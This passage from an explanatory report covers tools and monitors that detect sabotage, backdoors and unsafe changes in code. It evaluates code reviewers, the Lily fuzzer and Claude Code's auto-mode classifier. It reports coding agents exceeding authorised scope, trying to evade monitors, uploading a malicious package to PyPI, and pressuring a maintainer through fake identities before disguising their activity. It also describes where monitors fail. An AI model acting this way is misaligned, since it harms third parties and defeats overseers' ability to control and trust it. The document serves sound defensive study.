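CodeRabbit blocked slightly more of the pull requests, but in at least eight of its 24 blocks it had not found the flaw that mattered. PRGuard named clearly more flaws in total, but its whole lead comes from the 12 cases it had discovered. In the other 19 cases, each tool named the flaw in 12. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of those 12 cases favours PRGuard, and they do not offer the comparison as a general ranking. A flaw that one version of PRGuard has already found is likely to be easier for another version to find. The finding about CodeRabbit is more reliable because the researchers did not choose any cases based on its reviews.

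Chen and colleagues also ran CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known kinds of coding mistake without a language model. Its standard security rules applied to 21 of the 31 cases. CodeQL identified none of the flaws, and the one serious problem it reported was not among them. A pull request that passes this kind of scan may therefore still be missing an important check.

### Missing checks and code outside the diff

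Fourteen of the 31 flaws were missing checks. CodeRabbit and PRGuard each blocked nine of these pull requests, but CodeRabbit named the missing check in three and PRGuard in nine. Nine of the 14 come from the set that PRGuard discovered, which probably exaggerates the difference. Still, CodeRabbit named 13 of the 17 flaws of other types, which suggests that missing checks are hard for AI reviewers as well as for people. In the experiment on input validation, far fewer people found the unchecked number than found the SQL injection.

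The location of the evidence also seems to matter. In seven cases, a reviewer could confirm the flaw only by reading files that the pull request didn't change. CodeRabbit named none of these flaws, compared with 16 of the other 24. The seven flaws were of several types, so a weakness with one type doesn't explain the result, though the sample is small.

An automated reviewer can easily overlook a missing check if it sees only the diff. Chen and colleagues tested PRGuard on 12 such cases twice, once with only the diff and once with the related code as well, using its full procedure. With only the diff, it blocked one of the 12 using GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none using DeepSeek. With the related code and full procedure, it blocked six using GPT-5.5 and five using DeepSeek. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the additional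 code and how much from the way PRGuard used it.

Letting an AI agent search the whole project didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave a commercial Codex agent seven unsafe pull requests, twice each, and let it open any file. In three of the seven, the only sign that a check was missing was that similar code elsewhere had one, with nothing in the program linking the two places. The agent blocked these pull requests in four of six attempts but never named the flaw. It did better on the other four, where the evidence was in the files that the pull request changed, and named three of the flaws. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but an agent that objects to the right pull request for the wrong reason is no more useful here than CodeRabbit was.

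The deleted permission check in the invoice fix should be easier to catch, and MalPR-Bench includes 37 cases much like it. Each reverses a real security fix, so the diff removes a protection. PRGuard identified the removed protection in all 37 cases with either model, but it blocked only 33 of them with DeepSeek and 26 with GPT-5.5. A maintainer who looked only at whether the tool allowed the merge would have missed the warnings on the others.

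The reversed protection was apparently the main change in each of these diffs, but the invoice fix mixed it in with a rename and a retry. The 37 out of 37 result may therefore be a little optimistic for a change that combines several edits. It is still the most encouraging result for this kind of edit, and it suggests that maintainers should read an automated reviewer's comments even when the reviewer approves the change.

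### False alarms and changing verdicts

With GPT-5.5, PRGuard wrongly blocked five of the 50 harmless pull requests (10%), and with DeepSeek it wrongly blocked four (8%). The researchers gave CodeRabbit only six of those pull requests, and neither tool blocked any of the six, so the results don't show which tool raises fewer false alarms.

The harmless cases were unusually difficult because each contained a complete security fix, and its unsafe counterpart differed only in lacking some or all of the protection. A reviewer that objects to any change in sensitive code would block both. Ordinary pull requests include many corrections to documentation and page layout, which should cause fewer false alarms, but the benchmark includes none.

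PRGuard's verdicts were also unstable. When Chen and colleagues reran it on 44 of the unsafe pull requests, its blocking decision changed in eight cases with GPT-5.5 and 11 with DeepSeek. The flaw it named changed in only two and three cases, respectively. Whether PRGuard blocks an unsafe pull request therefore depends partly on chance, even when the model has identified the problem.

### Unsafe does not mean malicious

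Chen and colleagues call all 89 unsafe pull requests malicious, but the word describes the code's effect rather than the people who wrote it. In 40 of them, a security fix leaves part of the problem unsolved. Most of these come from the histories of real projects, where developers overlooked something and fixed it later. The researchers made the other seven by leaving one protection out of a complete fix. They also made the 37 reversed fixes, which no contributor submitted in that form.

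The remaining 12 pull requests are real, and Chen and colleagues do not suggest that anyone planted the flaws on purpose. In one, an online shop looked up orders by number without checking whose they were, so a stranger could change the delivery address on someone else's order. Someone writing the invoice fix in good faith would have made much the same mistake. The 12 came from a set of about 890 old pull requests, which a language model narrowed to about 80 promising ones. PRGuard blocked 19 of those, and the researchers confirmed 14 of the flaws in the source code and demonstrated 12 of them in practice.

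The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool recognises unsafe code, not sabotage. In red-team studies, testers imitate an AI agent working against its user. These studies suggest that a tool's results on ordinary flaws can overstate how well it detects an author who is trying to avoid notice. Examples include *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026).

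### A reviewer that looks for intent

At least one company does ask a language model about intent. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, describes the purpose of its tool, BewAIre, as detecting "changes with intent to cause harm (not accidental vulnerabilities)". According to Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, BewAIre gives a language model the diff and some details about the author and the project. The model labels the change benign or malicious and gives its reasons, and the company's security engineers investigate the alarms. Datadog's developers open nearly 10,000 pull requests a week.

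The size of a change affects the model's judgement as well as people's. Early versions of BewAIre did well on short changes and worse on very long ones. The engineers now split a long diff into pieces, have the model judge each piece, and treat the whole change as malicious if the model flags any piece as malicious.

Datadog reports an accuracy above 99.3% on a test set of several hundred pull requests. Most of those were evidently harmless, so a tool could score well by approving nearly everything. Balanced accuracy is more useful because it averages the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed. Datadog reports a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. If almost all the harmless changes passed, the tool must have caught at least about 87% of the malicious ones.

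The reported false alarm rate is 0.03%, or about three a week at Datadog. A single false alarm among several hundred pull requests would exceed that rate, so the figure probably comes from the months when the tool ran on the company's own code. The first prototypes had a false alarm rate of more than 10%, which Lamb and colleagues considered unsustainable. They lowered it over six months by rewriting the instructions, collecting examples and excluding known safe patterns. PRGuard's rate of 8% to 10% on security fixes is close to the prototypes' rate, although the two sets of harmless changes are very different.

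Datadog has since added a second stage. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a model that is cheap to run and screens every change, and a more capable agent that investigates those that look suspicious. The agent can open other files, check whether earlier commits hid something that the final diff no longer shows, and look into the author's history. On 690 test diffs, this reduced false alarms from 17 to zero and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%, which corresponds to one error. Since there were no false alarms, that error must have been a missed malicious change. The screening stage alone also appears to have missed one. The agent can't catch such a change because it only sees what the first stage flags.

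These figures come from Datadog, which sells the product. The test set mixes real attacks, simulated ones and harmless changes, some of which look risky at first. The attacks that Datadog describes in detail are blatant, like the PHP backdoor. Their code steals passwords or runs a program from a stranger's server. A model can infer intent in such cases because hardly anyone would write that code by mistake.

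It is much less clear how BewAIre would classify the invoice fix. Lamb and colleagues write that a legitimate change to permissions "can look indistinguishable from abuse". If the model treated the deleted check as an honest mistake, labelling the change benign would be correct under its instructions, but customers could then read each other's invoices. Datadog uses BewAIre alongside other tools that look for ordinary vulnerabilities, which is sensible because a detector of bad intent alone would protect a project poorly from mistakes by well-meaning contributors.

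The agent's use of author history also carries the risk to newcomers discussed earlier. In one published example, the agent counted against the author that the account was seven days old and had no followers. The code was plainly malicious, so these details hardly mattered, but they could decide an ambiguous case.

### Comparing the old program with the new one

Kokkonis and colleagues took the other approach and built Lily, a tool that runs the program. They presented it at a software engineering conference in October 2026. Lily looks for backdoors by comparing two versions of a program, either from before and after a single commit or from consecutive releases.

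Lily relies on fuzzing, running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer makes small random changes to existing inputs and keeps the changed inputs that make the program execute code it had not reached before. While the program runs, Lily records its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to, for example, open a file, start another program or use the network. The combination of system call types that an input produces roughly describes what the program did with that input.

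Lily first runs the new version on the inputs saved from earlier rounds of fuzzing, and treats every combination that occurs as normal for that version. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces any other combination, Lily runs the old version on the same input. If the old version behaves the same way, the change isn't responsible and Lily ignores it. If the old version behaves differently, Lily raises an alarm, because the behaviour is both new since the old version and unusual for the new one.

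Suppose the invoice program gains a feature that records every export in a log file. The old version never wrote to that file, so a tool that only looked for new behaviour would raise an alarm at the first export. Lily would treat these writes as normal because the new version also makes them when it handles the ordinary saved inputs. If a damaged invoice has always made the program start a repair tool, Lily would raise no alarm either, because the old version does the same thing, unusual as it is. A typical backdoor meets both conditions for an alarm, because the old version doesn't contain it and in the new version it stays inactive until someone sends the secret input.

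Kokkonis and colleagues also tested versions of Lily that used only one of the two conditions, to measure how much combining them helps. The table gives the share of test runs on harmless changes that ended in a false alarm.

| Lily raises an alarm if the behaviour is | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| New compared with the old version | 10% | 58% |
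| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Looking only for new behaviour worked especially badly on releases, because a release combines months or years of legitimate changes. A new feature can still meet both conditions if only a new kind of input triggers it, because none of the saved inputs would have triggered it. The low rates in the bottom row suggest that this was uncommon in the projects tested.

### How often Lily was right

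The researchers tested Lily on 13 backdoors in well-known open-source programs. Three reproduced real attacks, and the other ten came from a collection the same team had created for testing such tools. They put each backdoor into one commit and up to four releases of the program, and ran Lily 20 times on each because fuzzing is partly random.

Lily detected the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs on commits (90%) and in 828 of 1,000 runs on releases (83%). On releases, the rate was 100% for seven of the 13 programs but only 39% for the image library libpng. The lower rates came mainly from older releases with immature harnesses, the small programs that pass the generated inputs to the software. Extending a run to as much as an hour raised the rate only slightly.

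Lily caught every backdoor at least once in the 20 runs, and caught the one from the PHP incident in 16 of them. But a project that ran Lily once per commit would have only one chance to catch each backdoor.

Lily raised false alarms on harmless changes in 17 of 8,640 commit runs and 43 of 1,000 release runs. Forty of those 43 came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile, which Lily flagged in every run. Excluding those two releases, the false alarm rate for release runs was about 0.3%.

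The tool wrongly flagged several kinds of honest commit as possible backdoors. Twelve of the 17 false alarms came from four huge merges in PHP, each bringing in changes from all over the program. Three came from a commit in the programming language Lua that extensively reworked memory management while fixing a bug. Another followed a change to libpng's harness, and the last came from a commit in the file server ProFTPD whose behaviour varied from run to run.

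The Lua commit resembles an unrequested change because the developer set out to fix something and also restructured the code around it. The commit set off a backdoor detector, and the giant restructurings that coding agents occasionally produce might do the same. Such an alarm is a reason to check the lines Lily points to, but the size or untidiness of the change may well explain it.

Kokkonis and colleagues compare these results with those of Ganz and colleagues, who used a neural network to find unusual commits in a project's history. Kokkonis's team could not get that program to run, so they used its published figures and compared the two methods on PHP, the only suitable project both teams had tested. They write that Lily raised no false alarms on PHP, compared with a rate of 8.25% for the network, but their own results list 12 false alarms in 720 runs, a rate of 1.7%. That is still much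 lower than the network's rate, but the two teams tested different commits and counted in different ways. The methods also use different evidence, so a project could use both.

### Seven lines out of 1,407

Lily's reports are short because they include only the changed lines that ran when the suspicious input arrived and also led to the unusual system calls.

One of the real attacks shows how much reading this can save. In July 2011 Chris Evans, the author of the file-transfer program vsFTPd, announced that the copy of version 2.3.4 on the official download site appeared to contain a backdoor. A certain pattern of characters in a username gave an outsider control of the server. Evans noted that the attacker had not tried to disguise the code.

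The attacker replaced the finished package on the download site without ever submitting the change for review, so the first people who could have noticed it were those who installed the package. Comparing it with the previous release would have shown 1,407 changed lines in five files, nearly all of them legitimate. When Kokkonis and colleagues ran Lily on the two releases, it narrowed these to seven lines in one file.

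Anyone who knows the programming language can see what those seven lines do, and no legitimate feature of a file server would need them. So Lily can show a person evidence of intent, even though it doesn't classify code by intent. This backdoor, like the PHP one, was intentional in Thomas and Francillon's terms.

The reports for the other programs were similarly short, averaging between 1 and 12 lines. This was true even for PHP, whose releases differed by more than two million lines on average. The researchers read the reports and found that each one pointed to code that revealed the backdoor.

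In the vsFTPd case, checking the package's signature would also have worked, and is much simpler. Evans had signed the genuine package in February 2011, and the altered one did not match his signature. Solar Designer (2011), in *vsftpd download backdoored*, called the incident a great example of why maintainers should sign their releases and distributions should verify the signatures. Shnurapet, in *vsftpd in the news*, forwarded Evans's announcement to a Fedora mailing list and asked whether Fedora verified signatures when building its packages.

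However, a signature shows only who made a package. It exposes an outsider who swaps the file, but it would not have exposed Jia Tan, who was entitled to sign xz Utils releases. Comparing the program's behaviour doesn't require trusting its publisher. The researchers tested 13 backdoors but not the one in xz, so their results don't show whether Lily would have caught it.

### Code that the tests never run

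A tool that monitors a running program can check only the code that runs. Kokkonis and colleagues found that, across 337 commits that changed code, fuzzing reached about 32% of the changed lines on average. Coverage of individual commits ranged from almost none to complete. It was low mainly because developers had written the harnesses for other parts of the program or had not yet finished them. The projects' current harnesses usually cover such commits almost completely, so the average should improve as developers maintain their harnesses. Developers of a project without a harness would have to write one before using Lily.

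Since Lily caught all 13 backdoors at least once, all of them must have been in code that the generated inputs could reach. The 90% and 83% detection rates therefore apply only to backdoors in reachable code, and given the 32%, the rates for all changed code would be lower. When Lily finds nothing, the maintainer should check how many of the changed lines ran. The result is reassuring if most of them did, but if few did, the change still needs as careful a reading as before.

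Good coverage would not help much with the invoice fix, because Lily looks for hidden functions and deleting a permission check adds none. When a customer exports somebody else's invoice, the program loads a record and prints it, as it does for any other export. One ordinary test for unauthorised exports would help more.

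## What monitors of coding agents can tell about intent

Reading or running a code change shows what it does, but not how the author came to write it. If the author is a coding agent, its log may show this. A monitor, a system that judges an agent's actions as well as the code it delivers, can use the user's request, the commands the agent ran, and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before acting.

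If an agent had made the invoice fix, a code reviewer would see the same diff in each of the following three cases, but the log would differ. The log might show that the agent opened every page that calls `export_invoice`, found a permission check on each, and then deleted the one in the function. It might instead show that the agent had just read a web page where a stranger had planted an instruction to remove the check. Or it might show that the user typed "drop the duplicate permission check" halfway through the session, which would mean the deletion was requested but left out of the description.

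### One response to four causes

Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve its commands and file changes. In auto mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, makes most of these decisions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch to 24 March 2026. Auto mode has since become the default mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

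Auto mode blocks a dangerous action whether it comes from overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions or a goal of the agent's own. Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two because it had examples of them from internal testing. A block therefore suggests that the command was risky and that the user hadn't authorised it, but not why the agent tried to run it.

In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. The command alone might look like an attack on a colleague's work, but the request makes it look like a bad guess about which job the user meant.

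Some routine actions skip the classifier because Anthropic considers them harmless or easy for a person to review later. For the rest, the classifier first decides without reasoning whether to block the action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again and reasons before giving a final answer. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

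As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions planted in the results can't reach the classifier. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the agent's commands, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

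### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary commands from its employees' sessions, real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and synthetic attempts at data theft.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
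| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the first stage stopped. The 17% is about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to, even though its input included the user's own words. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

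### Paid testers and the classifier

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that the feature was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. Few people seem to do so. Users accepted 93% of permission requests at the time and 97% by August, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment on how well users read those requests.

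A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused just six of the commands it allowed, so neither stopped the other 110.

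The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Code reviewers similarly tend to give less attention to files near the end of a diff.

The testers probably did worse than developers would at their own desks, because they had no code of their own to lose and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. The classifier's 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Its 0.4% false alarm rate suggests that it didn't simply block everything, although that figure comes from an earlier test on different commands. So the experiment is good evidence that people who approve a long series of commands stop reading them, and weaker evidence that the classifier has better judgement than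 a person who does read them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task.

In the test closest to sabotage, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the project, such as whether the code was public, it missed 7%. Anthropic says that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use.

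### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The tests used AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not.

Part of the gap exists because auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting the classifier, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the other 160, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues do not think these results contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

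Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later explained the difference in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own automatic checker. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete the old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say whose files they are. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved.

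Across the three products, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so these figures mostly measure how often a checker failed to guess an unwritten rule. The people who rejected the 52 actions in Anthropic's test were mostly judging actions from their own sessions, and could object to an action without having written a rule against it.

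Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that spelled out the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | Allowed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

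The percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's percentage came from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its checker allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the same requests.

A stronger checker model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more harmless actions with this model. Even when the limits were stated, Codex's checker sometimes classified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because it rated the likely damage as low.

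With the original requests, out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. This suggests that they had overstepped because they didn't know the limits. An alert about an agent that crossed an unstated limit is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. The sentences added to state the limits came from the answer key, though, and few users would describe them so completely.

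### Monitoring everything the agent saw and did

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the coding traffic from agents it used internally. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

The agents were sometimes too eager to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged it. Some tried to upload files to the public internet, and some tried to get past a monitor. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had motives beyond the task, even though a person who avoided monitoring at work would look guilty. It also found no real case of sabotage or scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of one's own.

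Even a full log can leave an agent's intent open to interpretation. In one case, an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent began to answer with text that resembled a user's commands, including an order to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

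Finding no sabotage is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have noticed it. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, but employees mostly report what is easy to see. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model might cover for another copy of itself, so it had several models, including older ones, check each session.

OpenAI later paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause but did not accept monitoring as a lasting answer to models that get around their instructions whenever this helps them finish a task.

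### Separating recklessness from concealment

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines why Claude models broke into real systems during four security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it.

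In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

For the new assessment, the investigators first tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original session, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model tended to interpret the evidence in a way that let it continue.

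They then edited the log and let the model continue from there, to see what would change its behaviour. Just before it committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

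In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays of the unchanged log, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Making the company look even more real had no effect, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A model intent on harming the company would presumably have ignored both. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 was reckless, because it attacked a real business without checking whether it was allowed to.

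The investigators found no attempt in any of the incidents to hide evidence of what the model had done, and no goal beyond the exercise. They are less sure that Mythos 5 was candid about what it believed. When they interrupted the session to ask whether its actions might cause real harm, it said they might in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they told it the answer was private. Tools that examine a model's internal activity showed weak signs of unspoken doubts. METR, an independent evaluator, is also investigating the incidents.

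Mythos 5 did try to hide its actions in a different test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access for a security exercise. One agent opened a pull request that would have put malicious code into a real open-source project, and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

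Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks it was still trying to complete the exercise, though AISI is not certain when the agent knew that the people and the project were real. The agent was arguably overeager by Lim and Neo's distinction, since it seems to have been working for the people who set the exercise. But its pull request was an attack on the project that received it, so an agent's goal alone is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The maintainer could see only the code and the accounts supporting it, while anyone reading the log could see that one agent was behind them all.

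### How far to trust written reasoning

Anthropic tested how a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning would have handled three of the incidents. Given the whole log, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor also accepted this. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed another incident, involving an unreleased research model, if that model had not noticed and written about the harm it was causing.

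Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't read the reasoning, would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because these looked like a normal part of the exercise. Judging each log both with and without the reasoning would have helped in these cases, because each version showed something the other didn't.

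An agent's written reasoning, like a pull request's description, comes from the author of the change. A reviewer should take it very seriously if an agent writes that it is removing a permission check to get at other customers' invoices. If the agent instead writes that the check is a duplicate, its commands can help support the claim. For example, an agent that opened every page that calls the function before deleting anything at least did the checking that an honest explanation would require.

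Questioning the agent afterwards is less reliable. When the investigators asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company, it conceded every time that it had no permission. Neither answer shows what the model assumed during the attack.

A single session can also make a model's intentions look better than they are. The research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but when the investigators replayed that moment many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

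Training can make written reasoning less informative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in some training runs. Developers try to avoid this because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to leave out whatever lowers its reward, while behaving as before. Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, partly to fix the problem.

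In February, the model's developer had also noticed it addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The developer traced the habit to training tasks that did mention one, and rolled the training run back three days to remove it. A person reading such a comment in a pull request could easily mistake it for a colleague's explanation, even though the model learned to write such comments from tasks that scored its work.

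## How much an unrequested change should raise suspicion

An unrequested edit, an odd code comment or an alarm from a tool is evidence of sabotage only if it occurs more often in sabotage than in honest work. How suspicious a reviewer should be after seeing it also depends on how common sabotage is in the first place. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

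The odds of sabotage before considering the evidence come from the base rate, the share of all changes that are sabotage. If one change in 10,000 is sabotage, the odds are 1 to 9,999. A sign multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of sabotaged changes that show the sign divided by the share of honest changes that show it. If a sign occurs in 60% of sabotaged changes and 20% of honest ones, its ratio is 3, so seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 9,999, or about one chance in 3,300. A sign with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

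### The ceiling for "nobody asked for this"

How much an unrequested change should raise suspicion depends on the ratio of how often sabotage includes one to how often honest work does. Nobody has measured the share for sabotage, but it can't be more than 100%, so the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by the honest share. Tian and colleagues found refactoring in 21.43% of agents' patches and 36.72% of human ones, on tasks that had not asked for it. If honest authors make unrequested refactorings that often, the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.2143, or about 4.7, for agents and 1 ÷ 0.3672, or about 2.7, for people. Even a ratio of 4.7 would raise a one-in-10,000 chance of sabotage to only about one in 2,100.

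These ceilings are approximate. The agents' ceiling would rise to between 7 and 9 if we counted only the refactorings that AI judges rated unnecessary or badly done, which appear in 11% to 15% of agents' patches. It would fall again if we included other kinds of unrequested change, such as the retry in the invoice fix.

The true ratio is probably well below the ceiling, because a saboteur can also do harm within the requested code. If half of all sabotage contained an unrequested change, the ratio for agents would be 2.3. A diff with no unrequested changes would then have a ratio of about 0.64, which is only slightly reassuring.

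Narrower signs can have much higher ratios. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one honest change in 1,000 removes a permission check for no reason related to the task, and that one sabotaged change in ten does. That ratio of 100 would raise a one in 10,000 chance of sabotage to about one in 100. A deleted check in the invoice fix would still be an honest mistake about 99 times out of 100, but it would be far stronger evidence of sabotage than the rename.

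### A million changes

The same arithmetic applies to automated reviewers. Suppose a million changes include 100 acts of sabotage. The table shows what would happen if each tool performed as it did in its tests, and compares the tools with a rule that flags every agent-written patch containing refactoring. For the rule, the table uses the maximum possible detection rate, 100%.

| What raises the flag | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Sabotage flagged | Honest changes flagged | Share of flags that are sabotage |
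|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any refactoring by an agent | 100% at most | 21.43% | 100 | 214,000 | 0.05% |
| Lily, on commits | 90% | 0.2% | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 68% (43 of 63) | 10% (5 of 50) | 68 | 100,000 | 0.07% |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 78% (49 of 63) | 8% (4 of 50) | 78 | 80,000 | 0.1% |

Lily detects more than either version of PRGuard, but its result is better mainly because its false alarm rate is low. Its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 0.2, or 450, compared with 6.8 and 9.7 for PRGuard. Even so, Lily would raise 22 false flags for every correct one.

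Trying to catch every backdoor can make each flag less likely to be right. When Kokkonis and colleagues ran Lily 20 times on each change, it flagged every backdoor at least once, but it also flagged seven of the 432 harmless commits (1.6%) at least once. At these rates, a project that investigated every change flagged in any of 20 runs would catch all 100 saboteurs but also flag about 16,000 honest changes, so only 0.6% of its flags would be right.

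The comparison is unfair to PRGuard because it looks for unsafe code in general, so many of its flags on ordinary changes could mark real but accidental flaws. Such flaws are common. *Trust and the Linux kernel* (Kroah-Hartman, 2025) reports that 13,587 of the 79,662 kernel commits in 2021, or 17%, were tagged as fixes for earlier commits. Not every bug is exploitable, but if 1% of honest changes contained a vulnerability, the million changes would include about 10,000 accidental vulnerabilities and at most 100 planted ones. Even a reviewer who had confirmed a vulnerability would then have only about a 1% chance of having found a saboteur.

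The test results may also not apply to ordinary work. Chen and colleagues call their pooled results descriptive, not an estimate for pull requests in general. Even on security fixes like the 50 in the test, PRGuard's actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

### What is known about the base rate

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, and no published study gives the real rate of sabotage in code changes. Kokkonis and colleagues checked their 432 ordinary commits by hand and found no backdoors, but a sample that small can rule out only rates above about 0.7%.

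The closest large count is of prompt injection attacks, not sabotage in code changes. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden instructions meant to turn someone else's AI agent against its owner. GitHub doesn't display this text, but an agent receives it. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items.

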